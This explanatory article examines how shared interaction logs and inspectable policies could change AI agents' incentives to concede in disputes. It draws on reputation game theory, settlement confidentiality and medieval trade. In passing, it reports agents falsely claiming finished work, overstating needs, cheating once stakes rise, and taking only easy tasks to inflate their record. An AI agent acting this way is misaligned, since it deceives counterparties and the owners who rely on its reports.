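# Shared interaction logs and inspectable policies as sources of reputation between AI agents

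## How one AI agent can learn what another will do

An AI agent is software that acts for an owner with some independence. Most agents today run on a language model, a program trained on large amounts of text that can write text and, when connected to other software, operate it. When two agents with different owners bargain, trade or threaten one another, each does better if it can predict what the other will do. People in that position rely on reputation, which they piece together from memory, gossip and published reviews. Agents may have two better sources. One agent could read complete logs of another's earlier disputes, and it could read or test the policy that will decide the other's next move. Researchers disagree about how this would change what an agent loses by giving in to a demand, and about whether the logs would still matter if the policy could be inspected.

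### What an agent is, and how two of them come into dispute

Unlike an ordinary chatbot, an agent chooses the steps itself. *Designing Loyalty* (2026), an issue brief from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), gives the example of travel, where a chatbot drafts an itinerary when the user asks for one. An agent given a goal works through the booking sites, compares prices with what it has learned about the user's tastes and willingness to pay, and buys the tickets. Some systems do more of this alone than others.

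*Dissociative Identity* (Hu, Rong and Van Kleek, 2026) lists the parts of an agent: the trained model, the system prompt (the owner's standing instructions), the rules on which tools the agent may use, the code that ties the steps together, an external memory, and whatever text the model is processing at the moment. An owner can change any of these separately, and any change may alter how the agent behaves. The agent's configuration is the combination in use at a given time.

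Companies already use AI agents to negotiate supplier contracts and close deals at scale, while still working out how much authority to give them, according to the trade-press report *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can’t* (PYMNTS, 2026). Consumers may also come to use such agents. In *Les agents IA négocient à votre place*, Loupia (2026) imagines a buyer's agent and a seller's agent haggling over a second-hand bicycle. Loupia also reports that before the AI company Anthropic sends its own agents into such bargaining, it is consulting law firms on how lawyers defend a client without crushing the other side.

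Many encounters between AI agents should end well. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, describes two personal assistants whose users want the same holiday accommodation on the same date. One assistant pays the other to yield, and the one that yields can spend the money on something its user wants more. Tomašev and colleagues expect such bargaining to become too fast for people to supervise in real time.

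Some interactions between agents will end badly. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes agents that report a job as finished when it isn't, or overstate how urgently they need a shared resource. An agent may also deal honestly for a long time and then cheat when the stakes are highest, and a stronger agent may build its strategy around a flaw it finds in a weaker one. An agent's owner may sincerely promise fair dealing, but whether the promise holds depends on how the agent interprets it while running.

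Two agents can fail to agree even when both act in good faith. *When Pricing Agents Meet Buying Agents* (Xie, 2026) models this with two agents that apply the same fairness rule to different information. To illustrate, suppose an item costs the seller 40 and both agents want to split the gain from the sale equally. The seller's agent estimates that the buyer values the item at 100, so it asks for 70. The buyer's agent puts the value at 80, so it will not pay more than 60. The sale falls through, although any price between 40 and 80 would have left both owners better off.

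### The firm and its claimants

For example, a firm might have an agent that handles claims against it, such as refunds and penalties for late delivery. Many claimants' agents approach it, one after another, and each can either demand 1 (say, a thousand dollars) or leave the firm alone. If a claimant makes a demand, the firm's agent either pays or refuses. A refusal leads directly to a dispute that costs the firm 3 and the claimant 2.

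| What happens | Firm | Claimant |
|---|---|---|
| No demand | 0 | 0 |
| Demand, and the firm pays | −1 | +1 |
| Demand, and the firm refuses | −3 | −2 |

The set-up assumes that the demand itself starts the procedure, so a claimant cannot withdraw after a refusal, though it would like to because it loses 2 in the dispute. It also assumes that the numbers are the same whether the claim is honest or made up.

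Suppose the two meet only once and both know the table. If the claimant makes a demand, the firm will pay, because it loses 1 by paying and 3 by refusing. The claimant can work this out in advance, so it makes the demand and gains 1 instead of 0. The firm therefore loses 1 to every claimant it meets in this way, even though a dispute would hurt the claimant too.

The firm's payment is a concession, which means giving a counterpart what it demands to avoid the losses of a dispute. Resolve is the willingness to accept those losses rather than concede. With these payoffs the firm has no resolve. A firm that lost only 0.5 in a dispute would have resolve, because it would lose less by refusing than by paying.

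Game theorists have two standard tests for a solution like this. The first is Nash equilibrium, which *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* (Clifton, 2020) defines as a choice of strategy by each player such that no player can benefit by deviating alone. The outcome above is a Nash equilibrium, but so is one in which the firm plans to refuse every demand and the claimant therefore makes none. The claimant would lose 2 by making a demand, and the firm loses nothing from its plan as long as no demand arrives. If a demand did arrive, though, the firm would not carry out the plan. Subgame perfection, the stricter test, rules out such cases by requiring every player's plan to be its best choice at every point the game could reach, including points the plan is meant to prevent. Only the outcome with the demand and the payment passes both tests.

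This is why a promise to refuse is not believable by itself. Even if the firm announces that it never pays, it still prefers losing 1 to losing 3 when a demand comes. To be believed, it needs a commitment, a step that makes going back on its promise impossible or expensive. It could, for instance, deposit a bond of 2.5 with a third party and forfeit it if it ever pays a claimant. Paying would then cost 3.5 and refusing 3, so it would refuse. The bond deters only claimants who know about it. Clifton illustrates this with the game of Chicken, in which two drivers head straight for each other and the one who swerves loses. A driver can win by throwing out the steering wheel, but has much less reason to do it if the other driver cannot see it happen.

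With the payoffs in the table and no uncertainty, disputes never occur. Real disputes do occur, and they waste value. In the table, paying moves 1 from the firm to the claimant, while a dispute destroys 5 of their combined payoff. Clifton, whose research agenda for the Center on Long-Term Risk concerns conflict between powerful AI systems, draws on the political scientist James Fearon, who asked in 1995 why rational states fight wars. Fearon gave three explanations: the parties may be unable to commit to a settlement, they may hold private information that they have reason to misrepresent, or the thing they are fighting over may be impossible to divide. Clifton thinks indivisibility is the weakest explanation. Two countries that trust the same war simulator could run it once and give the whole territory to the simulated winner, so that each has its true chance of winning without fighting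 the war. An agent's logs and policy bear on the other two problems, commitment and private information.

Suppose the firm's cost of a dispute is private information, so the claimant has to estimate the chance *q* that the firm will refuse. The claimant's expected payoff from a demand is (1 − *q*) × 1 − *q* × 2, or 1 − 3*q*, so it demands if *q* is below one third and stays away if *q* is above. If a dispute cost the claimant only 0.5 instead of 2, it would demand whenever *q* was below two thirds.

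### Logs, ratings and policies

One way the claimant can estimate *q* is from the firm's past conduct. An interaction log is a full, lasting record of what an agent did and said in an earlier encounter, including the demand, the arguments, any threats, and the result. Suppose the claimant reads the logs of the firm's last ten disputes and finds that the firm refused four times. Taking 0.4 as the chance of refusal, the claimant expects to lose 0.2 by making a demand, so it doesn't make one. If the firm had refused only three times, the claimant would expect to gain 0.1 and would make the demand.

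That one extra concession therefore cost the firm more than the 1 it paid. An agent's reputational stake is what it loses in later encounters because others learn what it did in this one. Refusing today costs the firm 2 more than paying. If a concession that everyone can see brings three further demands, and the firm pays them all, the stake is 3 and refusing would have been cheaper. If only the original claimant knows, and comes back once, the stake is 1 and the firm was right to pay. The stake serves the same purpose as the bond. This arithmetic assumes that claimants treat past refusals as a guide to future ones, even when they suspect that the firm would rather pay than fight. Formal models of reputation address whether they should.

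"Reputation" more often refers to honesty than to toughness. In *Tempting the Agent* (2026), which deals with markets for AI services, an agent weighs the lasting value of its good name against the immediate gain from cheating a customer. Protecting its reputation gives the agent a reason to behave decently, whereas in the claims example it gives the firm a reason to fight even when the claimant is right.

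Someone has to keep the logs and have a way to share them. In late 2025, *Agentifying Agentic AI* described most agent systems as carrying nothing over from one interaction to the next, so they couldn't track who had behaved well. Stanford HAI's brief of August 2026 already assumes agents whose memory persists across sessions and platforms, but that memory is held by one agent. Tomašev and colleagues distinguish one agent's trust in another from a consensus that a community reaches by pooling what its members have seen. Only that consensus gives the firm a reason to worry about claimants it has never met.

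A rating summarizes past conduct. In Hu and colleagues' account, an agent does something, the people and platforms around it judge the act against their norms, and the judgments add up to a score under the agent's name. This process loses detail. They point out that nearly all listings on the rental site Airbnb sit between 4.5 and 5 stars, partly because reviewers have grown more lenient. In the claims example, a firm might have 4.6 stars for "handling of claims". A claimant wants to know whether the firm pays when someone threatens it, but could not learn this from the rating. It could learn this from the log, where it could also see that three of the four refusals concerned claims without a receipt, and conclude that its own well-documented claim stands a better chance.

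Some summaries keep more detail, such as the signed digital credentials that Tomašev and colleagues propose. For example, a marketplace certifies that an agent completed its transactions. The agent stores the certificate, and a later counterpart checks the signature and accepts it if it trusts the marketplace. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) considers a tamper-proof ledger of completed tasks, but warns that an agent could make even this record look better by accepting only easy, low-risk work. An accurate record may therefore mislead others about what the agent would do in a harder case.

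The third thing a claimant might know is the firm's policy, meaning the rule, program or trained network that determines what its agent does in each situation. Policy inspection means reading or testing the policy before the agent acts, which lets the claimant work out *q* without the agent's history. If the claimant finds an instruction to refuse every demand, and has reason to believe that the firm cannot change it in the meantime, *q* is 1 and the claimant would lose 2 by making a demand. If the claimant finds that the agent pays every claim that comes with a receipt, it attaches a receipt, so *q* is 0 and it gains 1.

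*Intelligent AI Delegation* distinguishes black-box monitoring, which covers only an agent's inputs, outputs and their consequences, from white-box monitoring, which also covers its internal states and reasoning. Black-box access is usual when the agent belongs to someone else. *Constitutional governance for societies of AI agents in the built environment* (2026) describes a tenant's agent that has to deal with agents from unfamiliar vendors that run models whose origin it cannot inspect. Even white-box access is limited, because the reasoning a language model writes out does not always match what goes on inside it.

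A policy can also be clear and still not settle a dispute. For example, a claimant who reads that the firm pays "all claims that are probably valid" still does not know whether the firm thinks their claim is probably valid. In Xie's model, proof of the seller's rule can assure a buyer that the seller's agent will not overreach, and proof of the seller's information can justify a high price. Verification prevents the trade from failing only if it covers the point on which the two sides disagree.

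### Two claims and four positions

Two debatable claims about AI agents follow from this. First, when full logs circulate among many counterparts, each concession harms an agent's reputation more than it would in a private dispute. Second, when counterparts can inspect an agent's policy, they have less need to infer its behavior from its past. The second effect would weaken the first. If claimants could always read the firm's policy and rely on it, the record of its last ten disputes would barely change their expectations, so the firm would have less reputation at stake in each new dispute.

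Formal economic models of reputation support the argument that shared logs make every concession riskier, since later claimants can read about it and try for the same. Research on medieval trade and on online marketplaces such as eBay gives reason to think that shared records help prevent conflict, because third parties who learn of misconduct can refuse to deal with the offender. Work on program equilibrium, in which programs read each other's code before they act, suggests that an agent that can read its counterpart's policy doesn't need the counterpart's history. Hu and colleagues argue that language-model agents cannot carry a reputation at all, because an owner can swap an agent's parts, copy it or discard it at almost no cost. They hold this regardless of what is recorded in registries such as ERC-8004, the blockchain-based identity and reputation layer that *Can Trustless Agents Be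 Trusted?* (2026) examines.

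## The case that shared logs make every concession more costly

A visible payment plausibly attracts further claimants, but it is harder to show that this follows from rational behavior. If every claimant knows the firm's payoffs for certain, a log of past disputes should not change what anyone does. *Reputation and Imperfect Information* (Kreps and Wilson, 1982) traces this result to the economist Reinhard Selten, who called it the chain-store paradox in 1978.

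Selten's chain has a branch in each of many towns. In one town after another, a local rival decides whether to open a shop. If it does, the chain either shares the market or starts a price war that costs both of them money. The claims example has the same structure. Suppose the firm will meet exactly ten claimants, one at a time, and each can read the log of every earlier dispute. It seems sensible for the firm to refuse the first demand or two, losing 3 each time, so that later claimants make no demands.

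But when the tenth claimant makes its demand, there is nobody left to deter, so the firm pays, just as it would in a single encounter. The tenth claimant knows this and makes the demand even if the log shows nine refusals in a row. Refusing the ninth claimant therefore gains the firm nothing, so it pays the ninth as well. The same reasoning applies to the eighth and so on back to the first, so all ten make demands and the firm pays them all. Selten did not think a real chain store would behave like this. According to Milgrom and Roberts (1982), in *Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence*, he expected it to fight the early rivals and share the market only towards the end.

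### A small doubt about the firm

Two papers in the same journal issue, one by Kreps and Wilson and the other by Milgrom and Roberts, answer by dropping the assumption that rivals are certain what kind of player the chain is. In Kreps and Wilson's model, rivals think there is a small chance that the chain enjoys price wars. In Milgrom and Roberts's, they suspect that it may be following a simple rule, such as fighting every newcomer. A player that always takes one fixed action is called a commitment type. The suspicion is plausible for software agents, because an owner can write "refuse every demand" into an agent's instructions in a minute. Milgrom and Roberts think it is reasonable for ordinary companies too, because a company may have bound itself in advance, be run by a committee with mixed motives, or misjudge how rivals will react.

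Once this doubt exists, a single payment in the log ends it, because a committed refuser never pays. The firm is then known to be an ordinary one, Selten's reasoning applies, and every remaining claimant makes a demand. Refusing keeps the doubt alive, so an ordinary firm with enough claimants still to come will refuse just as a committed one would. The claimants can work this out, so they make no demands. In Kreps and Wilson's example, a rival gains as much from a shared market as it would lose in a price war. A one-in-a-thousand suspicion that the incumbent will always fight then keeps rivals out as long as more than ten towns remain.

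Deterrence weakens when few encounters remain. Kreps and Wilson follow a chain whose rivals think there is a one-in-ten chance that it enjoys price wars. Rivals stay out until three towns are left, when the next one enters. A chain that doesn't enjoy price wars then sometimes fights and sometimes gives way. If it gives way, the last two rivals also enter. If it fights, the suspicion that it enjoys price wars rises to one in four, and the next rival may or may not enter. For deterrence to work, the firm in the claims example needs more claimants ahead of it than this chain needs towns, because refusing costs it an extra 2 and each claimant it deters saves it only 1. Kreps and Wilson find that the basic pattern still holds when the payoffs change in this way.

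Even less doubt can be enough. Kreps and Wilson, crediting Milgrom, note that the firm may refuse even when every claimant knows it would rather pay, as long as the claimants aren't sure that the others know this too.

It matters what the doubt is about, however. Kreps and Wilson admit that they chose a model in which a reputation is easily destroyed, which makes it more valuable. They also suspect that a theorist could get almost any behavior out of such a game by choosing the right small doubt, and they write that "nothing in the theory of games will help one to do this." Milgrom and Roberts tried a variation in which the rivals also suspect that the chain might always give way, and the only effect was to encourage an early test of the chain.

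### How many readers it takes

Real claimants may not draw such a drastic conclusion from one payment. Suppose instead that a recorded concession raises the probability that each later reader of the log makes a demand by 0.1, and that the firm pays 1 for each extra demand. With *N* later readers, conceding costs the firm 1 now and an expected 0.1 × *N* later, while refusing costs 3. Refusing is cheaper once *N* exceeds (3 − 1)/0.1, which is 20.

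| Later claimants who read the log | Cost of paying, if each becomes 0.1 likelier to demand | Cost of paying, if each demands because of it | Cost of refusing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 2 | 1.2 | 3 | 3 |
| 20 | 3 | 21 | 3 |
| 1,000 | 101 | 1,001 | 3 |

The bottom row gives the strongest support for the claim. With 1,000 readers, the firm would be better off going through a dispute that costs it 100 than paying a demand for 1.

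The threshold of 20 assumes that each reader meets the firm once and that the firm cares about later losses as much as present ones. If a later loss counts half as much, the threshold doubles to 40. The calculation also assumes that a recorded refusal does not change how likely readers are to make a demand. If each refusal makes every reader 0.1 less likely to do so, the threshold falls to 10. Finally, the log has to record payments and refusals correctly, and readers have to treat a payment as a sign of softness, though it might only show that the claim was good.

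The assumption most likely to fail is that claimants read the log. If only one in twenty does, the firm needs more than 400 future claimants before refusing is worthwhile. Claimants also have no reason to look if firms never concede, because every log is then a list of refusals and they learn nothing by opening one. If opening a log takes any time or money, they will stop doing it, and the firm can then concede safely. This problem should be smaller for agents, which can read a thousand entries in seconds at close to zero cost, though it probably won't be absent.

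A shared log also adds nothing when the counterpart is always the same. Kreps and Wilson find that the chain store in their model behaves identically against many rivals who each appear once and against a single rival who returns every time, because the single rival remembers. The log gives strangers the information that a returning rival would already have. Milgrom and Roberts show that a reputation is worth more the more often its owner can use it and the less time passes between uses, and that the owner will accept larger losses to build it. An agent that handles in a week what a claims department handled in a year would, on this account, have more to lose from each concession.

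### A limit on the number of demands

Levine and Fudenberg (1989), in *Reputation and Equilibrium Selection in Games with a Patient Player*, address how much the firm would have to spend on refusals before claimants gave up. Their answer holds in every Nash equilibrium, so it does not depend on picking out the most sensible one. It uses the Stackelberg strategy, which is the fixed strategy the long-lived player would most like to commit to. For the firm, this is to refuse every demand, since nobody would then make one and it would lose nothing. If claimants give any positive probability to the firm being committed to this strategy, a patient enough firm does almost as well as if it were.

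*Reputation*, a set of MIT lecture slides (Manea, 2016), gives a short proof that limits how many claimants will make demands of a firm that always refuses. A claimant makes a demand only if it expects a refusal with probability below one third. Suppose the claimants start with a 1% belief that the firm is committed to refusing. A committed firm is certain to refuse, while the claimant put the overall chance of refusal below one third, so by Bayes' rule each refusal at least triples the belief. After four refusals the belief has risen from 1% to at least 81%, so a fifth claimant would expect a refusal with at least that probability and stay away. In general, the number of demands cannot exceed ln(prior)/ln(threshold), which here is ln(0.01)/ln(1/3) = 4.19, so at most four claimants make a demand.

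Four disputes cost the firm 12. An ordinary firm can always refuse every claim, so its expected total loss in any equilibrium is at most 12, however many claimants there are. A firm that claimants know will pay loses 1 to each of them, so it does worse once there are thirteen or more. Manea gives the bound for a firm that discounts the future. If each encounter counts 99% as much as the one before, four disputes at the start amount to an average loss of about 0.12 per encounter, compared with 1 for the firm known to pay.

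The limit changes little even when the doubt is much smaller. With a belief of one in a million, the limit is twelve demands. Milgrom and Roberts derive a similar limit for their chain and stress that it doesn't depend on the number of markets. The argument about logs relies on this. As more claimants read the log, the firm loses more from one visible concession, while the losses it must accept to build a reputation for refusing stay the same.

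Levine and Fudenberg note that the result needs modifying when the players move in turn, because opponents may be unable to tell different strategies apart. For example, a seller whom nobody trusts has no customers, so it cannot show that it would have treated them well. The claims example avoids this difficulty because any claimant who doubts the firm's resolve makes a demand, and the firm's refusal goes into the log.

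By this reasoning, shared logs make concessions more costly and disputes rarer. Milgrom and Roberts describe the same effect for their chain store, which seldom has to start a price war because the threat of one keeps away all but the toughest rivals. This could reduce fights over trifles, but after the fourth refusal, customers with genuine refund claims also stop asking. A log with four disputes followed by years without any might belong to a firm that treats everyone well, or to one that owes money to half its customers.

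### Disputes with an uncertain outcome

In the models so far, readers learn only from the firm's own choices. But many disputes go to a court or an arbitrator, whose ruling also goes on record. *Gambling Reputation* (Lee and Liu, 2013) models a firm that faces an endless series of claimants, each of whom demands a sum. If the firm refuses, a court decides, at some cost to the claimant. The firm knows whether its legal position is good or bad, but the claimants have to judge it from the record of settlements and verdicts.

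Suppose the court either dismisses a claim or awards 10. A firm in a good position loses one case in five and expects to pay 2 per case. A firm in a bad position loses three in five and expects to pay 6. Going to court costs the claimant 1. If claimants believe with probability *p* that the firm's position is good, they expect to gain 2*p* + 6(1 − *p*) − 1 = 5 − 4*p* from going to court. They could instead ask for 2, which the firm would pay in either position, and this is better for them when *p* is above 0.75.

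When *p*, the probability that the firm's position is good, is below 0.75, claimants ask for more and cases go to court. Each win doubles the odds that the position is good, and each loss cuts them to a third. If *p* starts at 0.5, two wins in a row raise it to 0.8, and all later claimants settle for 2. A loss in the first case lowers *p* to 0.25.

A firm in a bad position could settle now for 5, which is what the current claimant can expect to get in court. But settling would reveal its position, and everyone afterwards would demand 6. In court it expects to lose 6, only 1 more than by settling, and with luck it will pay 2 instead of 6 from then on, so it takes the gamble. Lee and Liu prove that the more such a firm cares about the future, the wider the range of reputations at which it goes to court. In the limit, it does so at every level of reputation below the upper threshold. Even a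 firm with unlimited patience is never certain to succeed, whereas in Levine and Fudenberg's result refusing always works eventually.

Lee and Liu's real-world example is the drug company Merck, which refused to settle a wave of lawsuits and contested each one. It lost the first in 2005, with a verdict of $253 million. It fought on for two years, won most of the trials, and then settled another 27,000 cases for $4.85 billion, or about $180,000 each, far less than experts had predicted. The example fits the model well, but it is a single case in which the strategy worked, so we can't tell from it how often firms try the same and fail.

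This result is less favorable to shared logs than the limit of four demands. Higher stakes deter claimants when a refusal alone proves toughness, but when readers wait for the verdict, higher stakes send more cases to court, and each case wastes the claimant's cost of 1.

### Conceding where nobody can see

If publicity makes it harder to concede, people should try to concede in private, and they do. In international politics, a leader who publicly threatens another country and then backs down is punished at home. Political scientists call this an audience cost, and many of them have taken it to mean that only public threats are believable. Kurizaki's *Efficient Secrecy* (2007) models a crisis in which the threatened leader has a domestic audience too. A public threat makes it harder for the leader who issues it to back down, but it also makes it harder for the other leader to give in. In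 the model's equilibrium, a private threat is less credible but can be just as effective at getting the other side to give in, because the threatened leader can do so without being punished at home. The paper illustrates this with the Alaska boundary dispute, in which the United States and Britain disagreed over the border with Canada.

The claims example works the same way. If 100 claimants will read about a payment and each becomes 0.1 more likely to make a demand, paying costs the firm 11, so it refuses. If the claimant makes its demand privately, paying costs 1, so the firm pays. The firm is then better off by 2 and the claimant by 3 than in the dispute that a public demand would have caused.

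This effect is best studied in litigation. In *Revelation and Suppression of Private Information in Settlement Bargaining Models*, Daughety and Reinganum (2013) describe their model of two people with similar injuries who could sue the same defendant, one after the other. The second will sue only if she finds out that this defendant was involved, which is most likely after a trial, less likely after an open settlement, and least likely after a confidential one. Every defendant, even one with little to hide, will therefore pay extra for confidentiality. The first plaintiff can ask for more and still settle with a wider range of defendants, so fewer cases go to trial. The second plaintiff may lose out, since she may never learn who harmed her.

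Suppose a defendant faces ten possible later plaintiffs, each of whom would cost it 1 if they heard about the case. Each hears about it with probability 0.9 after a trial, 0.5 after an open settlement and 0.1 after a confidential one, so the expected later losses are 9, 5 and 1. The defendant would therefore pay up to 4 more for a confidential settlement than for an open one.

The same numbers count against the simple claim that shared logs make every concession more costly. In this model a trial attracts more attention than a settlement, so refusing to settle costs the firm more than conceding openly. A shared log's effect on a firm's willingness to concede depends on the difference between what readers infer from a payment and what they infer from a fight. Readers of a log full of disputes about the same faulty product might conclude that the firm is tough, or that the product is faulty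 and they have a claim. Daughety and Reinganum report a model by Che and Yi in which both effects occur. A defendant who will probably lose settles more early cases to avoid a damaging precedent, while one who will probably win provokes more trials to set a helpful one.

A complete and automatic log would prevent private settlements. The log could instead record that a dispute took place and keep its terms confidential, but this may not hide much, because readers can draw conclusions from the fact of a confidential settlement, as Daughety and Reinganum point out. A firm that refuses every demand has no settlements to keep confidential, so a claimant who sees "terms confidential" can rule out that the firm always refuses. To concede without losing a reputation for refusing, the firm would have to keep the whole encounter out of the log.

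### When the claimant has an audience too

All the results about deterrence assume that only one side plays repeatedly. In the standard model, as MIT's *Reputation Effects* (2024) describes it, a single long-lived player with private information faces a series of opponents who each play only once. A person claiming a refund fits the role of a one-time opponent, but a company whose agent files claims for 50,000 customers will meet many firms. If those firms can read a log that names both parties, they will learn whether the company is willing to make demands of a firm that refuses them, so the company will also have a reputation to protect.

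The limit of four demands then fails, because it relied on claimants staying away whenever they expected a refusal with probability above one third. A claimant with a reputation to build may go ahead even when that probability is 0.9, to impress the firms it will meet later. Wolitzky (2024) notes in the MIT lecture slides *Bargaining with Incomplete Information or Reputation* that Levine and Fudenberg's theorem doesn't work against a long-lived opponent. Instead, there is a war of attrition, in which each side keeps fighting in the hope that the other will stop first.

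In the simplest version that Wolitzky presents, the winner gets a prize worth *v* and each side loses 1 per unit of time while the fight goes on. In the symmetric equilibrium, each side gives up at a rate of 1/*v*. If the prize is worth 20 and time is measured in hours, the two sides together give up at a rate of 1/10 per hour. The fight then lasts ten hours on average, and each side loses 10 on average, so their combined losses equal the value of the prize. If the prize consists of what the winner gains in later encounters, doubling the audience on both sides doubles *v* and the average fight lasts twenty hours, so a bigger readership does make disputes worse when both sides have an audience.

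Kreps and Wilson reach a similar result when their chain faces a single recurring rival whose own payoffs are uncertain. They compare this contest to the game of Chicken. Both sides keep fighting, each more convinced with every round that the other may enjoy it, until one gives in. Either may fight even when it is almost sure from the outset to lose money in the short run. If one side starts with a much stronger reputation, the other may give up immediately. When the two reputations are evenly matched, neither side can expect to gain anything from the fight.

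Kreps and Wilson also studied a chain store that is unsure about its rivals when each rival appears only once. Almost every weak rival stays out at the first opportunity, because it has no later encounters in which pretending to be strong would help it. Whether shared logs calm disputes or prolong them would then depend largely on who is making the demands. Agents that act for many customers at once would be more likely to prolong disputes, because they do have later encounters.

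The evidence from human bargaining supports part of this. Wolitzky reports field studies of union contracts in which strikes were more frequent and longer where private information was more uncertain, as the theory predicts. In laboratory experiments, hidden information clearly changes how people bargain, though there is no strong evidence that they play the equilibrium strategies. But the bargaining literature also finds more compromise than war-of-attrition models allow for, and one side rarely gives in completely. A halfway concession would be harder for the next reader of a log to interpret than a plain payment or refusal.

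## The case that shared records keep the peace, from medieval traders to online platforms

Most readers of a log would probably be ordinary trading partners, who want to know whether an agent keeps its word and can avoid it if it doesn't. Economists call it community enforcement when third parties punish misconduct that did not harm them. The models of deterrence instead treat every reader as a possible claimant looking for a firm that pays.

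Suppose an agent sells goods for ten merchants, earns 1 a year from each, and could steal goods worth 5 from one of them. If only the victim dismisses it, the agent needs five years to lose as much as it stole. If all ten dismiss it, it loses 10 in the first year, so the theft doesn't pay.

### Letters between Maghribi traders

The best-known historical example is the Maghribis, Jewish merchants who traded across the Muslim Mediterranean in the eleventh century. A merchant in Egypt might ship goods to Sicily, where an agent sold them and sent back the proceeds. The merchant could not see what price the agent got, so the agent could report a lower one or keep the goods. Greif (1993) argued in *Contract Enforceability and Economic Institutions in Early Trade* that the traders solved this by forming a coalition whose members hired one another as agents, exchanged news about how agents behaved,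 and refused to hire anyone who had cheated a member.

The evidence comes mostly from letters that survived in a synagogue in Old Cairo, where people stored old papers in case they contained a reference to God. In *The Maghribi traders*, Greif (2012) discusses Abūn ben Sadaqa, a trader in Jerusalem whom others accused of embezzling a fellow Maghribi's money. Abūn complained in his letters that a former associate was ashamed to receive mail from him and that nobody would trade with him any more. By Greif's account, merchants as far away as Sicily cut ties with him. Abūn later cleared his name but had little success rebuilding his network.

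*Trading on Reputation*, Faille's review of Greif's later book in Reason magazine, describes another dispute. Sumhun ben Da'ud, a Tunisian trader staying in Sicily, had asked his associate Joseph in Old Cairo to pay two of his creditors. Joseph, who presumably thought Sumhun was cheating him, neither paid them nor went to court. The creditors wrote angry letters to traders around the Mediterranean, and Sumhun protested that "my reputation is being ruined."

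Edwards and Ogilvie, in *Contract Enforcement, Institutions, and Social Capital*, reject this history. They write that none of Greif's examples shows that a coalition existed, and that the traders used courts to enforce agreements with agents. They accept that some traders had trusted associates who helped to enforce contracts informally, but say this network had no clear membership and wasn't closed to outsiders. In their view, the Maghribis combined reputation with law, much as European merchants did.

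In his reply, Greif says he never denied that the traders used courts. He asks whether it was the courts that kept distant agents honest. Among all the sources his critics cite, he counts only four disputes between merchants and agents in the Jewish courts and none in a Muslim court. He also objects to their reading of the Abūn case, where they took *majlis* to mean a court of law, because the word could refer to any hall where people gathered.

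Edwards and Ogilvie answer that the surviving papers are a biased sample and can't show how often traders went to court. If so, a count of four court cases is weak evidence against their view, but the letters are also weak evidence for a coalition. Both sides accept that traders cared what others heard about them, and Greif adds that courts helped reputation work by defining misconduct and making it public. The two sides disagree about whether reputation would have been enough without the courts.

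### When strangers know nothing, and when they carry a label

Milgrom, North and Weingast (1990), in *The Role of Institutions in the Revival of Trade*, worked out what traders must know about one another for a boycott to work. In their model, two traders meet, and each either deals honestly or cheats. If both are honest, each gains 1. A trader who cheats an honest partner gains more than 1, and the partner loses. If both cheat, neither gains anything.

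If everyone knows how everyone else behaved, honesty can last even when the same two people rarely meet. The next partner cheats whoever cheated last time, and a trader who fails to carry out this punishment becomes the next target. If partners never meet twice and know nothing about each other, nobody can punish cheating, and in every equilibrium everyone cheats every time.

The economist Michihiro Kandori studied the cases in between, in a dissertation that Milgrom and colleagues cite and in a 1992 paper on social norms and community enforcement. Suppose that traders have no records but belong to a closed community where they may meet again. They could adopt the rule that anyone who meets a cheat will cheat everybody from then on. One act of cheating then spreads until it reaches the person who started it, and the fear of this can keep everyone honest. The number of cheats can double in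 each round, so a community of 1,000 could collapse in as few as ten rounds. A single mistake is enough to start the spread, and Milgrom and colleagues report that Kandori considered such a system "brittle."

The 1992 paper removes this weakness by giving each trader a label that the next partner can see, such as "good standing" or "bad standing." Partners punish only those in bad standing, and everyone else keeps trading honestly. An offender who accepts the punishment for a set time returns to good standing. The label can't just record what the trader did last time, because a trader who cheated may have been punishing a cheat. Milgrom and colleagues cite Kandori's finding that traders in this game need to know at least two rounds of a partner's history. Later theorems give more detail about what records must contain.

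### The law merchant

Somebody has to keep the labels up to date. Medieval Europe had a body of commercial law called the law merchant, with judges who were often merchants themselves and had little power over a trader who had left town. Milgrom and colleagues model such a judge, with the great fairs of Champagne in mind. Each trade has five steps:

1. Before the trade, each trader can pay the judge to find out whether the other has an unpaid judgment.
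2. The two trade, and each is honest or cheats.
3. A victim can complain to the judge at a cost, but only after having paid for the query in step 1.
4. If the complaint is true, the judge orders the cheat to pay damages.
5. The cheat pays or refuses. If the cheat refuses, the judge adds the unpaid judgment to a permanent record.

The judge cannot force anyone to pay, but one of the paper's sample cases shows why a cheat would. Honest trade brings each side 1, and cheating an honest partner brings the cheat 3. A query costs 0.5 and a complaint costs 1. Half of any payment is lost, for instance because the cheat has to sell land to raise the money. Traders value each trade at 80% of the one before. The judge orders a payment that costs the cheat 2, of which the victim receives 1.

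The victim spends 1 on the complaint and gets 1 back, so complaining is just worthwhile. The cheat gained 2 more than an honest trader would have and then pays 2, so cheating brings no profit. A cheat who refuses to pay will find no honest partner again and so loses future trades worth 0.5 each after the query fee. Together these are worth 0.5 × (0.8 + 0.64 + …), or 2, which equals the payment, so paying is just worthwhile too. With these numbers, following the rules is only just worthwhile for everyone. Cheaper queries or more frequent trade would make it clearly better.

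Each trader pays 0.5 for the query instead of leaving others to pay for policing the market, because a trader who skips it loses the right to complain, and the partner, who knows this, will cheat. Together, the traders' queries make a bad record damaging. Nobody has to learn anyone's full history, because the judge only reports whether there is an unpaid judgment. When the system works, nobody cheats or complains, so the query fee is its only running cost.

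Dellarocas reached a similar result for online markets. In the model, buyers rate each sale as good or bad, and the site publishes the totals for recent sales. Publishing a seller's detailed history would not make this market more efficient. If the aim is honest trade, a full log may add little to a short, reliable summary.

Milgrom and colleagues note that merchants at the actual fairs did not have to query anyone, because officials controlled entry and kept out people with unpaid judgments. Edwards and Ogilvie, in *What Lessons for Economic Development Can We Draw from the Champagne Fairs?*, dispute the history here as well, and find that public authorities, not private judges, enforced contracts at the fairs. The model still shows that such a system could work, but the fairs may not be an example of it.

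### Ratings on eBay

Online marketplaces are a better test because they leave data. On the auction site eBay, buyers usually pay before the seller ships, so they bear most of the risk. Originally, each side could rate the other as positive, neutral or negative after a sale, and the site displayed a score next to each user's name.

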